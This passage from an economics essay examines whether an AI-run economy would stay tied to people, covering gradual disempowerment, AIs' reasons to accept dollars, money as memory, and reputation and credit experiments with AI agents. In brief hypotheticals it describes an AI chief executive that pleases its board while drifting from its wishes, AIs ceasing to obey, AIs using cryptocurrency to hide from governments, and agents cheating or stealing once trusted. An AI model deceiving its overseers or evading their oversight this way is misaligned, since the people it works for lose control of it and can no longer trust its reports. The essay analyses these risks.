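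Christiano replied that an AI that keeps the board happy day to day while moving ever further from what the board wants is a central example of a misaligned AI, one that does not do what its users want. An aligned AI chief executive would explain what was happening and return the money on request. Shulman added that aligned AIs would also warn governments that they were heading for disaster. The United States, its allies and China make up a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of its AI industry, so only a few governments would have to agree, and they would be trying to save their own lives.

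Critch was less confident, putting the chance at 10% or more that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. Christiano and Shulman seem to have the stronger argument about reinvestment, because faster growth alone doesn't take anything away from people who own shares. For the economy to drift away from people, either the funds would have to belong to nobody or the AIs running them would have to stop obeying, and governments would also have to leave the funds untaxed.

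### When people lose their wages

Most people don't own enough shares for any of this to help them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70%. It argues that the economy serves people mainly because they have money to spend, and that they have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing to workers.

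Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods a year. Workers earn $60 and spend it all. Owners receive $40, spend $10 and invest $30, so consumption is 70% of output. Then AI takes over all the jobs, and the owners receive the whole $100. If they still spend a quarter of their income, consumption falls to 25% of output. Every dollar still belongs to a person, but three quarters of output now goes into building machines.

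If output quadruples at the same time, total consumption rises from $70 to $100, but the people who used to live on wages get none of it. To bring consumption back to 70% of output, the government would have to tax the owners at 60% and give the money to people who would spend it.

L Rudolf L argued in December 2024 that governments would have less reason to do so. Modern states benefit from having skilled workers and a prosperous middle class, and workers can strike. Once AI does the work, those benefits shrink and strikes have little effect. The rich would also need other people less. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, but SpaceX overtook it with far less money because it had better people. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone with enough money could run a copy.

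*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI tokens (the units of text that language models process), compares such governments to oil states. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because governments funded mostly by oil have little incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for public jobs and generous subsidies. Those two countries are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens comfortable without giving them much say. *Position* recommends introducing the tax before governments lose the incentive to pass it, which makes sense whether the danger is poverty or a loss of political influence.

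Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first can easily lead to the second. Cheap robots can make more washing machines but not more land, so a person whose income stays flat while other buyers grow richer may eventually be unable to pay the rent.

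Replies to the paper have focused on a gap in this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages will disappear, but asks why AIs would end up with the money. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, companies can quickly make more chips and run more copies, and competition between the copies should push wages down to the cost of running them. If AIs still earn well, people can tax them at more than 50%. Competition doesn't force anyone to let AIs own things either, since a person can stay competitive by letting an AI invest on their behalf without supervision.

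The essay concludes that a small number of people would become extremely powerful. Its author finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose control if their AIs were truthful and obedient. That is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose, but it does little to reassure everyone else. The economy would still be tied to human values, but only in the thin sense that it followed people's spending, and fewer people would be doing the spending.

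The same essay describes how people might voluntarily give their money to AIs. Some come to believe that AIs deserve rights, or that it is fine for an AI to spend resources on goals its owner thinks are worthless. AI companies sell products that flatter their users and play down the long-term risks. More cautious people object, but they start fewer AI companies and become a shrinking minority. The author considers this scenario plausible but thinks concentration of power among humans is much more likely.

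One proposed remedy is to give everybody a personal AI to look after their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and states also pursue goals of their own. In its illustrative example, people have 60% of the influence in the world, and companies and states have 20% each. A company can afford much more computing power than most of its customers, so giving everyone an AI could easily leave an ordinary person in a weaker bargaining position than before.

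Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He regards gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if AIs do what their users want, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more power, and he doubts that humanity would survive it for long. His account seems to leave out resistance, an omission that Jedlička (2026) criticises in Kulveit and colleagues' work in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He says that their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas people have often organised against technologies and changed how societies used them. He thinks fear of what AI is about to do could cause a social upheaval before AI does it.

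Jedlička is surely right that millions of people won't lose their incomes without protesting. But strikes would achieve less once AI could do the strikers' jobs, so people who wanted to redistribute the profits would have a better chance while employers still needed workers. They might succeed, because a small minority can lose elections even if it owns the economy.

### What investment figures can show

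The national accounts are one place to look for signs of a closed loop. Consumer spending is still around 70% of US output, far more than private investment, which is a little under a fifth. But the big American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres for AI, and much of what they buy goes into making more AI.

That isn't evidence of a closed loop, because investment is spending on things that will produce something later. If a company builds a data centre in 2026 and sells its services to households until 2032, the construction counts as investment in 2026 and the households' payments count as consumption in the following years. China has invested around 40% of its output for most of the past two decades. Some of that money went on flats that nobody lives in, but the developers hoped to sell them to people.

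Investment also has to rise when growth speeds up. Suppose an economy's machines and buildings are worth three years of output, and 5% of them wear out each year. To grow by 3% a year, it has to replace that 5% and add another 3%, which takes 24% of its output (three times 8%). To grow by 20% a year, it has to invest 75%, even if every new machine will eventually make something that a person wants. An AI boom could therefore look much like the start of a closed loop even if people were saving for later, as Shulman recommended.

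How companies act when they expect people to buy less would reveal more. A chip maker that depends on human customers, even indirectly, will eventually cut production when those customers spend less, while companies in a closed loop would keep producing. It would also help to know whether the profits ever reach a person's bank account, and whether shareholders could get the money if they asked.

Rapid growth isn't reassuring either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control disappears. If Alexander's steel company bought a robot to dig more ore, the purchase would count towards GDP in the same way as a bakery buying a new oven.

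## Would AIs have any reason to accept dollars?

Dollars can affect whether an economy run by AIs goes well or badly only if the AIs accept them, and some people think they wouldn't. They argue that a dollar is useful only for what it buys, and an AI doesn't eat, travel or need a bigger house. If they are right, an AI that earns dollars must be earning them for a person.

### Wanting money without enjoying anything

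A retired couple may want $5,000 for a holiday they will enjoy, while a haulage company may want it for tyres to keep its lorries running. The company's demand for money is instrumental, meaning that it wants the money only as a means to something else.

An AI can have an instrumental demand for dollars without having feelings, as long as its goal costs something to pursue and sellers take dollars. In the first comment on the Slate Star Codex essay about the ascended economy, a reader called Graeme wrote that the AI in charge of an Amazon warehouse would clearly want more robots, batteries and oil. Graeme doubted that such wants could replace those of seven billion people, but they would be enough to give the AI a reason to accept dollars.

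The warehouse AI still works for Amazon's shareholders. Suppose instead that an AI has a goal of its own, such as proving theorems. It could do companies' bookkeeping for dollars and spend them on chips. That spending would be final demand, because the AI would be buying for its own ends, and the chip maker would earn as much from it as from a person. An AI whose goal takes no resources, such as a chatbot that only has to summarise a report, has no such reason to accept dollars.

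Ludwig von Mises, the critic of the state theory of money, argued in *Human Action* (1949) that people act only because they feel some unease, can imagine something better and expect that acting will help. Applied to AI, this would mean that a machine without feelings never really acts. Its purchases would be its owner's, much as a vending machine's sales are its owner's.

Whether an AI can have "unease" depends on what the word means. It may mean only that the buyer ranks one outcome above another and takes steps to reach it. Mises meant little more than that, since he counted giving to charity as an attempt to remove unease just as much as buying dinner. An AI with a goal would have unease in this sense. If unease has to be felt, most AIs may lack it, but prices don't depend on whether buyers feel anything, so a program's bid for wheat would push up the price of bread just as a hungry person's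 bid would.

Today the program is nearly always just passing on its owner's unease, as a defender of the objection can point out. But if the owner died and the program kept paying for its own server, the hosting company would still take the money. Whether an AI's spending serves a person depends on who controls the AI, and an AI without feelings could still be under nobody's control.

### Why dollars and not something else?

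An AI that wants money might still prefer a kind other than dollars. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expected bank savings to do worse in an AI future than shares in a nuclear power company, because AIs need electricity. The commenter asked why an AI would hand over real resources to someone who merely held fiat currency, and thought AIs would surely have a better way to coordinate.

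L Rudolf L answered that an AI would accept dollars because people and other AIs would give it valuable things in return. Payment systems for dollars also exist, so AIs would have little reason to build new ones unless they wanted to hide from governments or needed more capacity than the financial system could provide. In either case, they could use cryptocurrency.

The commenter replied that adopting an existing money transfers real wealth from the adopters to the people who already hold it. AIs could avoid this by starting a new blockchain and using its coins. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that none of them can alter it alone.

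This is a good objection to using Bitcoin. There can never be more than 21 million bitcoins, so if AIs wanted a large stock of them, the price would rise and today's holders would gain. The objection is weaker for dollars, because banks can create more of them. If AIs wanted an extra $1 trillion and the Federal Reserve kept prices steady, banks would create much of that money by making loans. An AI-run firm could borrow dollars without first selling goods to people who already held them. Its net cost would be the interest on the loan minus the interest on its deposit. Most of the gain would therefore go to banks and the Federal Reserve rather than to existing holders. Economists call this gain seigniorage, meaning the real goods an issuer gets by creating money.

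A new coin has the same problem. Somebody has to receive the first coins, and the other AIs may have no reason to give up real resources for something a rival has just invented. If every AI received an equal share to keep things fair, one AI could claim a million shares by running a million copies of itself.

### How many dollars would AIs need?

The cost of using dollars depends on how many of them AIs would have to hold at once. Economists estimate this with the equation of exchange:

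money × velocity = value of trade

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar changes hands. Suppose that AIs trade $10 trillion of goods and services a year, and that holding dollars costs them 3% a year in lost interest and inflation.

| Times a year each dollar changes hands | Average time a firm keeps it | Dollars that AIs hold | Yearly cost of holding them |
|---|---|---|---|
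| 1 | A year | $10 trillion | $300 billion |
| 10 | About five weeks | $1 trillion | $30 billion |
| 1,000 | About nine hours | $10 billion | $300 million |
| 100,000 | About five minutes | $100 million | $3 million |

If each dollar changes hands ten times a year, the cost is $300 on every $100,000 of trade, which might be worth avoiding. At 1,000 times a year, the cost falls to $3, which seems too little to justify designing and defending a new currency.

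Fast settlement makes dollars very cheap for AIs to use, but it also means that dollars hardly tie AIs to people. If each dollar changes hands 1,000 times a year, AIs need only $10 billion for $10 trillion of trade every year. To get those dollars, they would have to give people at most $10 billion of goods, once. If they later gave up dollars, they would have only that $10 billion to get rid of, about 0.05% of the M1 money supply.

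AIs would also have little reason to care what a dollar would be worth a year later. If prices rose by 50% a month, the usual threshold for hyperinflation, people with savings accounts would be ruined. But an AI that spent its dollars within nine hours would lose at most about half a percent of their value, which it might treat like a card fee.

However, AIs may not spend as fast as the payment system allows. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in charge of a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. The researchers gave 20 of them 5,000 rupees each, and 311 simulation steps later those agents still had 96.7% of the money.

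Agents like these would need to hold far more dollars than the lower rows of the table suggest. But Regmi and colleagues also found that changing the underlying language model changed every outcome they measured, so hoarding may be a quirk of particular models. Hoarding would also be an odd way to do business, because a firm that sold things for dollars and never spent them would in effect be giving its products away.

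### Why a useless token can stay in use

L Rudolf L answered that AIs would accept dollars because others do. This is circular, but Kiyotaki and Wright's *On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (1989) showed that this kind of circular acceptance can sustain itself.

Their model is a stricter version of the problem that Alex, Rohit and Maya had with apples, chickens and toothbrushes. It has many traders of three kinds: apple growers who want chickens, chicken farmers who want toothbrushes, and toothbrush makers who want apples. Each trader can store only one item, and storing it is a burden in every round. Apples are the hardest to store and toothbrushes the easiest. Traders meet in random pairs and swap only if both agree. Anyone who gets the item they want uses it up and makes another of their own product.

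An equilibrium is a situation in which no trader could do better by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium, apple growers accept toothbrushes, which they don't want, and pass them on to chicken farmers. Toothbrushes serve as money because they are easy to store. In another, chicken farmers also accept apples, the hardest good to store, because they expect to pass them on quickly to toothbrush makers. Kiyotaki and Wright concluded that what becomes money depends on beliefs as well as on the goods themselves.

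They then added a useless token. As in Jiang and colleagues' later model, it can circulate only if traders expect others to accept it.

The smaller a trader's profit margin, the more confident it has to be that it can spend the dollars it accepts. Suppose an AI sells a service for $1 that costs 60 cents to supply. It loses 60 cents if it can't spend the dollar and gains 40 cents if it can, so it should accept the dollar if it thinks the chance of spending it is above 60%. If the service cost 98 cents to supply, the chance would have to be above 98%. Traders may therefore be quicker to stop accepting a currency when competition has reduced their profit margins. But an AI whose dollars are refused can try another seller. Even if half of all sellers refuse dollars, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen sellers will take them is over 98%.

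Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1989) tested whether very simple AIs would discover money for themselves. Their traders started with random if-then rules, such as "if I have a chicken and you have an apple, refuse". The program strengthened the rules that had worked well and made new ones from them. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* reruns the experiment with 150 traders, 48 of whom start with a useless token. After 1,250 rounds, 22% of one kind of trader and 37% of each of the other kinds held a token.

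Those percentages are weak evidence on their own, because nobody could use up the tokens, so somebody always had to be holding them. Better evidence is that all three kinds of trader gave up goods for tokens, and tokens for the goods they wanted, without being given any rule that tokens were useful.

The experiment did favour the tokens, which cost nothing to store, while goods cost between 9 and 29 units a round. In runs without tokens, the traders settled on the good that was cheapest to store, even when theory predicted that patient traders would also accept the one that cost the most to store. If modern AIs learned the same way, they would drift towards whichever money had the lowest fees, much as Menger would have expected.

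Agents built on language models may be less likely to invent their own money. Imas and Krishnan let some of them give each other IOUs, but the IOUs never became money, even though the agents said in conversation that using them that way would be smart. When the researchers supplied a ready-made money and an exchange, every trade succeeded. More capable agents may be better at creating money, but agents like these would accept whatever money already existed.

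A rival currency with lower fees wouldn't necessarily drive out the dollar. *Fiat Money in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model* (Aiyagari and Wallace, 1992) showed that traders can go on valuing a fiat money that isn't the cheapest thing to store, and that two fiat monies can circulate side by side. According to *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (Kiyotaki, 1989), people can also go on accepting a fiat money despite transaction costs and taxes on using it. But *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* (Kiyotaki, 1992) noted that people won't accept an object that is especially expensive to hold.

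### What could make AIs switch?

Governments can make money expensive to hold by issuing too much of it. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (2018) finds that heavier seigniorage, which works like a tax on money holders, may lead some traders to keep their goods instead.

Whole countries have moved away from fiat money. *Compute As Money* (2025) gives the examples of China, which returned to silver in the 1910s after the Qing dynasty fell, and Zimbabwe in 2024. Zimbabwe's new currency was backed by gold, but the central bank devalued it by 43% within six months. Zimbabweans had lost faith in their own government's money, yet they kept doing most of their trade in US dollars, which are also fiat money.

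If AIs keep each dollar for only a few hours, inflation therefore seems more likely to make people give up dollars than to make AIs do so. A coordinated switch to another currency is a bigger threat to AIs' use of dollars. A shopkeeper who stops taking dollars before everyone else loses customers, which is why people tend to stick with a bad currency for so long. But millions of AI agents might run on the same model, and they could all switch at once if their developer changed which money they accept in a single update, or if they agreed on it among themselves.

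A survey from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gives a rough idea of how alike their preferences are. In *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, Danielian, Brown and colleagues put 28 financial scenarios to 36 models without giving them a list of currencies. Of the 9,072 answers, 48% chose Bitcoin, 33% chose stablecoins and 9% chose fiat and bank money. A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to stay worth one unit of a currency, nearly always the dollar, so a model that picks one has mostly picked dollars in another form. This makes the institute's headline, that 91% preferred digital money to fiat, misleading. For payments, 58% of answers were stablecoins or fiat. Bitcoin's share was highest for long-term savings, at 79%.

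Models from the same developer tended to make similar choices. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68% of the time on average, and OpenAI's 26%. By contrast, changing how much randomness the models used changed the overall share by less than one percentage point. An update to one company's models could therefore change the choices of many agents at once, though perhaps not the whole market. But the questions were hypothetical, and no model stood to lose anything by its answer. When Gizmodo asked chatbots about the survey, Grok agreed with the result, while ChatGPT and Claude objected to its framing.

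### Taxes, debts, courts and landlords

AIs might also need dollars for reasons that have little to do with what other AIs accept, most importantly to pay taxes. Imas and Krishnan mention the anthropologist David Graeber's argument that money emerged partly because states needed to collect taxes to pay for foreign wars. According to the state theory of money, taxes also help keep the dollar valuable.

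Suppose AI-run firms do $10 trillion of trade a year in their own coin and make $1 trillion of taxable profit. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, they owe $210 billion in tax, which they must pay in dollars. They owe this even if they never trade in dollars, because American tax law counts barter and cryptocurrency payments as income at their market value. So every year they have to sell $210 billion worth of something to people or firms that have dollars.

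This is a much stronger tie than the $10 billion they would need for fast trade in dollars. A firm can use the same dollar for trade a thousand times, but once it has paid a dollar in tax it has to earn another. The tie only helps ordinary people if the government spends the money on them. If it pays pensions, AI-run firms have to make things that pensioners want, or supply somebody who makes them, but if it buys missiles, the firms can earn their dollars back by making those.

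The firms that most need watching might owe the least in tax. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spends all its revenue on more machines may owe no federal income tax, so a steel company and a mining-robot company that sold only to each other could grow for years without needing dollars to pay it. Property taxes would be harder to avoid, except where local governments waive them to attract data centres.

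Debts also create a need for dollars, but only until the borrower pays them off. A firm that borrows $100 million for five years at 6% has to pay $6 million in interest every year and repay the $100 million at the end. After that it can borrow in another currency, if anyone will lend it. Inflation also weakens the tie, because if prices double, the firm can repay the same loan by selling half as many goods. An income tax keeps up with inflation because it takes a share of whatever the firm earns.

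Courts give firms only a limited reason to use dollars. American judges normally award damages in dollars, so a firm that breaks a contract may end up owing dollars even if the contract was in bitcoin. But courts will usually enforce a contract whatever currency it names, so a firm can stay within the legal system, as it must if it wants to be able to sue, without using dollars for its everyday trade.

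People who own land, power stations and chip factories can refuse to take anything but dollars. If an AI-run data centre pays $70 million a year to human-owned landlords, power companies and chip makers, it has to get $70 million a year even if its own customers pay in something else. If AI-run firms bought the land and the power stations, the data centre would need fewer dollars.

The owners don't need special skills to have something worth paying for. Landowners, for example, already charge for giving up the use of their land. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, guessed that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, and argued that people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. AIs can communicate with people. Grace accepted that AIs will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, but pointed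 out that even a creature with no skills can add value by moving out of the way.

But ownership would tie AIs to gold or euros just as well if the owners wanted them. Someone with $1 million in the bank depends on others continuing to want dollars, whereas $1 million of shares in a power company is a claim on a business that can ask for payment in anything. The commenter preferred the nuclear power company for this reason, but added that it might end up belonging to whichever AI had the best military robots.

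## Could AIs trade on promises and records instead of money?

AIs may have to earn dollars to pay taxes, debts and rent, but they could still trade with one another without using dollars. An AI could do a day's work because another AI has promised something in return, or because every trader can check a record of who keeps their promises. Some economists think money has only ever been a crude substitute for that kind of record.

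### Money as memory

*The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (Kocherlakota, 1998) gives an example in which John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas. Paul pays John for the apples, and John spends the money on bananas from George.

The same events can also be described as a series of gifts. John gives Paul apples, and George later gives John bananas because John has been generous. The money only shows George that John gave something to somebody. If George could look up every gift anyone had ever made, he wouldn't need the money. Each trader would have an imaginary balance that rose when they gave and fell when they received, and George would give to anyone whose balance was high enough.

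Kocherlakota took three standard models of fiat money, removed the money and gave every trader a complete history of past transactions. The traders could still achieve everything they had achieved with money. *Money is Memory* (1996), the technical paper behind this argument, proves more generally that traders can reach any outcome with memory that they can reach with money, though the reverse isn't always true. Neither money nor memory needs a court to enforce the trades. George gives John bananas because otherwise his balance won't rise, and other people will turn him away later.

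AIs could easily store a record of their trades. If 10 million AIs each made 1,000 trades a day and each entry took 100 bytes, the record would grow by a terabyte a day, which fits on one hard drive. Checking whether a seller kept its promise is much harder than storing the result.

Such a system might not get rid of money. If George accepts a higher balance because he expects to use it with somebody else, the balance is a medium of exchange, even without coins or notes. Most dollars already exist only as balances. Unlike with dollars, though, George could see how John earned his balance, and no bank or central bank would need to issue it.

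Money also works better than a full record in some cases. Kocherlakota mentioned a health insurer that can see all your medical purchases, works out that you're prone to heart disease and refuses to cover you. Paying cash would have kept those purchases private. AI-run firms could have the same problem. If a supplier can see that a customer has bought everything for a new factory except one part, it can charge a lot for that part.

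Jiang and colleagues found a stranger exception. Suppose there are only two meetings. In each, a producer can make something that costs $1 and is worth $3 to the other person. A producer who accepts a token in the first meeting can spend it in the second, but a token from the second meeting is worthless. If everyone knows which meeting they are in, the last producer refuses the token, so the first producer does too. If producers can't tell, they accept the token, because an even chance of spending it on something worth $3 is worth $1.50 on average, more than the $1 cost. A perfect record would reveal that the game was about to end, and all trade would stop. The example is contrived, but AIs that knew when their developer was going to shut them down could face a similar problem.

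### When do traders need money?

According to Jiang and colleagues, economists generally think money is necessary only when three conditions hold together: barter fails because traders rarely want each other's goods (the double coincidence problem), traders can't bind themselves to keep their promises (limited commitment), and they have imperfect information about how others have behaved.

In theory, AIs could do without money if any one of three conditions held. If barter were easy, they could swap goods. If promises were binding, they could all agree at the start to produce for whoever needed something. If everyone could see everyone else's history, they could refuse to deal with cheats.

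AIs have some new ways to make promises binding. An AI could show a trading partner its program, or its developer could train it to keep its word even at a loss. But the partner would have to check that the program it saw was the one running. Special hardware can help with this check, though nobody can yet reliably predict what a neural network will do by reading it. So AIs that don't already trust each other would probably still need a reason to keep their promises.

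### Can AI agents barter?

The double coincidence problem looks like the easiest of the three problems for a computer to solve. No two of the traders with apples, chickens and a toothbrush could make a deal, but all three would have been satisfied if Alex had given his apples to Maya, Maya her toothbrush to Rohit, and Rohit his chickens to Alex. A program with a list of what everyone has and wants can find circular trades like this.

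Rohit and Imas, whose language-model agents never turned IOUs into money, first tested whether barter alone would work. They gave each agent a different good and made it want another one. Each agent could take one action per round for several rounds, and it succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Rohit and Imas then added a central planner with full information, which helped slightly. Next they tried IOUs, which let a few more trades go through, but the improvement didn't last as the group grew.

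Finally, the researchers introduced money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. This made every trade succeed, and the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

Rohit and Imas concluded that AI agents need people to design institutions for them, such as marketplaces, payment systems and ways to check identity. That may be true of these agents, but the experiment doesn't show that money made the difference, because the last version added money, prices and a central marketplace together. The exchange also worked smoothly, and prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run, so the agents never had to deal with a shortage or a crash.

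The planner's failure is also odd. The agents found a way to satisfy everyone once they had money, so unless the exchange had extra goods in stock, the planner could have found one too. An ordinary program could have done it almost instantly from a list of goods and wants. The problem was probably the language model or the way it had to give instructions. A better planner might have made money unnecessary in this small economy.

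Rohit and Imas blamed the failure of barter on the number of possible pairs, which grows with the square of the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs and twelve form 66. That is a lot for agents that can act only once a round, but very few for a computer. Real traders have a harder problem because they want different amounts of many goods at different times. An apple grower who wants chickens in March may have no apples until September, so the chicken seller would have to deliver first and rely on a promise.

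### When does it pay to keep a promise?

Suppose two AI firms do each other a service every day. The service costs c to provide and is worth b to receive, so each firm gains b − c a day. If one firm takes the other's service and gives nothing back, it saves c that day. But its partner never deals with it again, so it loses b − c on every later day.

How much the firm cares about that loss depends on its discount factor, d, which is the value it puts on $1 tomorrow as a fraction of $1 today. A firm that is impatient, or that may not exist tomorrow, has a low d. The later gains are worth d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + …, which adds up to d(b − c) ÷ (1 − d). Keeping the promise pays if this is at least c:

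d(b − c) ÷ (1 − d) ≥ c, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b

The table applies this to a service worth $1. The last column assumes firms are perfectly patient, so d equals the chance of another trade.

| Cost of providing the service | Smallest d at which honesty pays | Average number of trades the firms must expect |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $0.90 | 0.9 | 10 |
| $0.98 | 0.98 | 50 |
| $0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

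Competition between AIs could make profit margins very thin, which makes promises harder to sustain. But frequent trading makes promises easier to sustain, and AIs can trade very often. Two firms that trade once a minute complete 1,000 trades in under 17 hours.

The formula assumes that every promise has the same value. An AI that has kept 1,000 promises worth $1 each might still break one worth $1 million. An AI that knows it will be shut down tonight has a d of zero, unless it cares what happens to its owner or its successor.

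The two firms don't need to meet again if they share a record with everyone else. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models strangers who meet at random and can see each other's history. A player who helps loses 1 unit of payoff, and the other player gains 2. If players can't change their names, everyone can cooperate as long as each player has at least a 50% chance of staying for another round, the same condition as the first row of the table.

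### New names, copies and altered models

A cheat who can change their name doesn't lose much. Friedman and Resnick showed that traders can still cooperate if they treat every newcomer badly for a while, because a cheat who starts again under a new name gets the same treatment. This is hard on honest newcomers, but they proved that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. For example, if everyone agreed to stop cooperating for good after a single case of cheating, one mistake would end all trade.

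An entry fee can also make new names expensive, though it shuts out honest people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent name in each community, without revealing the person's identity. That works for people because one person can't easily become two.

AIs can be copied, which complicates lending based on their records. Suppose lenders trust an AI with a good record to borrow $1,000. If its copies inherit the record, 1,000 of them can borrow $1,000 each, or $1 million in total, and all default. If they don't inherit it, every new copy has to earn trust from scratch, even though it would behave just like the original.

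The model behind an agent's name can also change. A firm could build a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) recommends discarding the old record and testing the agent again whenever the model changes. That is sensible if the firm admits to the change, but it means a firm that updates its model every month will never have a long record.

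A good reputation may even create the temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can steal some of what customers entrust to it. It attracts more business as its reputation improves, so it also has more to steal. Suppose it handles $10,000 a week, earns a 2% fee ($200), and could steal half the money ($5,000). If it can then buy a new identity for $50 but earns nothing until it has rebuilt its reputation, theft pays unless rebuilding takes at least 24 weeks.

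Gatta and colleagues also considered requiring the agent to put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. A $5,000 deposit would remove the profit from theft in this example, but the agent would have to tie up $5,000 to earn $200 a week. The deposit also has to be something other traders value, which probably means money or something very similar.

### Reputation systems for AI agents

AI agents already have a public reputation system called ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain and recording feedback about them. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and by May it had more than 170,000 registrations across three blockchains, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). But only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one working service.

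The feedback was worse. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as fake accounts acting together. Removing those accounts' reviews left 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum with no feedback, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. The registry doesn't let owners review their own agents, but an owner can easily open another account. A review typically cost about 5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

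Even with an accurate score, a buyer still has to decide how much to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer who relies on a score alone can lose any amount, and proposes limits on how much trust agents extend to one another. If honest agents will risk at most $500 on a group of strangers, the group can't raise that limit by adding a thousand fake members. This is consistent with Innes's account, since a promise is worth something only to people who have reason to trust the debtor.

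Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried to get round fake reviews by rating a seller on whether chains of payments connected it to sellers the buyer already trusted. They work at the research arm of Circle, which issues a dollar stablecoin, so they have an interest in agents paying with stablecoins. Their data covered 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million and averaging about 9 cents each. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what the buyers spent, and was around 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method.

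This is a clear improvement, but it works because a fake customer has to spend real money. AIs that relied on this kind of reputation system would still have to make payments.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying each agent to a verified person, so that a thousand recommendations from one person's agents count as one. This would work well for agents that have an owner, but an AI without one would have nobody to vouch for it. AIs that wanted to trade without people would need to tie their identities to something else that is scarce.

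### Do AI agents give each other credit?

The IOUs in the barter experiment achieved little, but agents in another experiment lent to each other without being told to. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 small worlds, each with six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents began with 38 units of a score called "energy". They lost 3 units a day plus a little for each call to the model, and shut down when they ran out. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day.

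The agents made 20 loans across the 24 worlds. They also ran for election to assign puzzles, and promised puzzles to their supporters. One agent won but left out a supporter, and later confessed, "I made you a promise and I broke it". In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers of energy. Some went to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge, and most of those transfers kept the recipient going.

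In a separate world without puzzles, six agents exchanged 83 messages and transferred nothing. When Zhang and Shang changed the rules so that running out of energy did no harm, agents made only one transfer across four worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. Agents seem to give credit when there is something worth lending and someone has a reason to want it.

This is still far from a credit economy. The average transfer was about 1.6 units, or half a day's charge. The researchers counted a loan only if energy went back within a day, so the 20 loans leave out any that borrowers never repaid. None of the dealings they counted involved a third agent accepting an IOU as payment.

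In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a larger market that did have money. Twenty-five agents from five model families hired each other for jobs such as coding and data analysis. After seeing the work, the customer could pay the full price or as little as half, and the result appeared on both sides' records. Agents in this market ended up 3.2 times as rich as agents that did all their own work, and those with better reputations tended to be richer.

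But about 42% of the deals ended in a dispute, and the rate didn't fall over time. Customers could tell excellent work from obvious failures but were bad at judging anything in between. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes, because they were franker about bad work. So even a perfect record of payments can be a poor guide to who behaved well, and a system that relied only on records would treat some honest agents as cheats. Liu and colleagues ran most of their variations, including the honesty test, only once, so the size of those effects is uncertain.

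### Cancelling debts without cash

Traders who owe each other money can often cancel most of the debt. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $90 and C owes A $80.

| Firm | Owes | Is owed | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $80 | −$20 |
| B | $90 | $100 | +$10 |
| C | $80 | $90 | +$10 |

If A pays $10 to B and $10 to C, that $20 settles all $270 of debt. This is called netting. *Balancing the Payment System* (Fleischman and Dini, 2020) shows that the cash needed to clear a whole network is the sum of the amounts by which firms owe more than they are owed. Here only A owes more than it is owed, by $20. If each firm had owed the next one $80, they would have needed no cash.

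The firms can't do this alone, because each one sees only its own debts. As Fleischman and Dini explain, someone has to gather records of the debts in one place and find the loops. AIs could do the arithmetic quickly, but a firm may not want its rivals to learn who its customers are.

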